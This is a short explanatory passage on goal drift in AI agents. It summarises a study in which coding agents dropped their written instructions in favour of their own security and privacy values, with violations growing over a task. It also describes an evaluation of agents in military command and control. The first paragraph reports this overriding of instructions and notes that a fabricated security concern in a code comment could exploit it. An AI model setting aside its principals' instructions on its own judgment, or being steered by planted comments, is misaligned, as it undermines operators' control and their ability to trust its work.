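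Agents may also drift towards particular values. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up either. Violations tended to increase as a task went on. An observer who knew only the written instructions might think such an agent was losing its goal, when it was moving towards values it already had. Someone could exploit this by inventing a security concern in a code comment.

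A capable agent should change its plans when circumstances change, so not every change of plan is drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that there is still no standard criterion for distinguishing adaptation from drift. An agent might reorder its targets because of new intelligence, which is adaptation, or because it misread its orders, which is drift, and the log of its actions could look the same in both cases.
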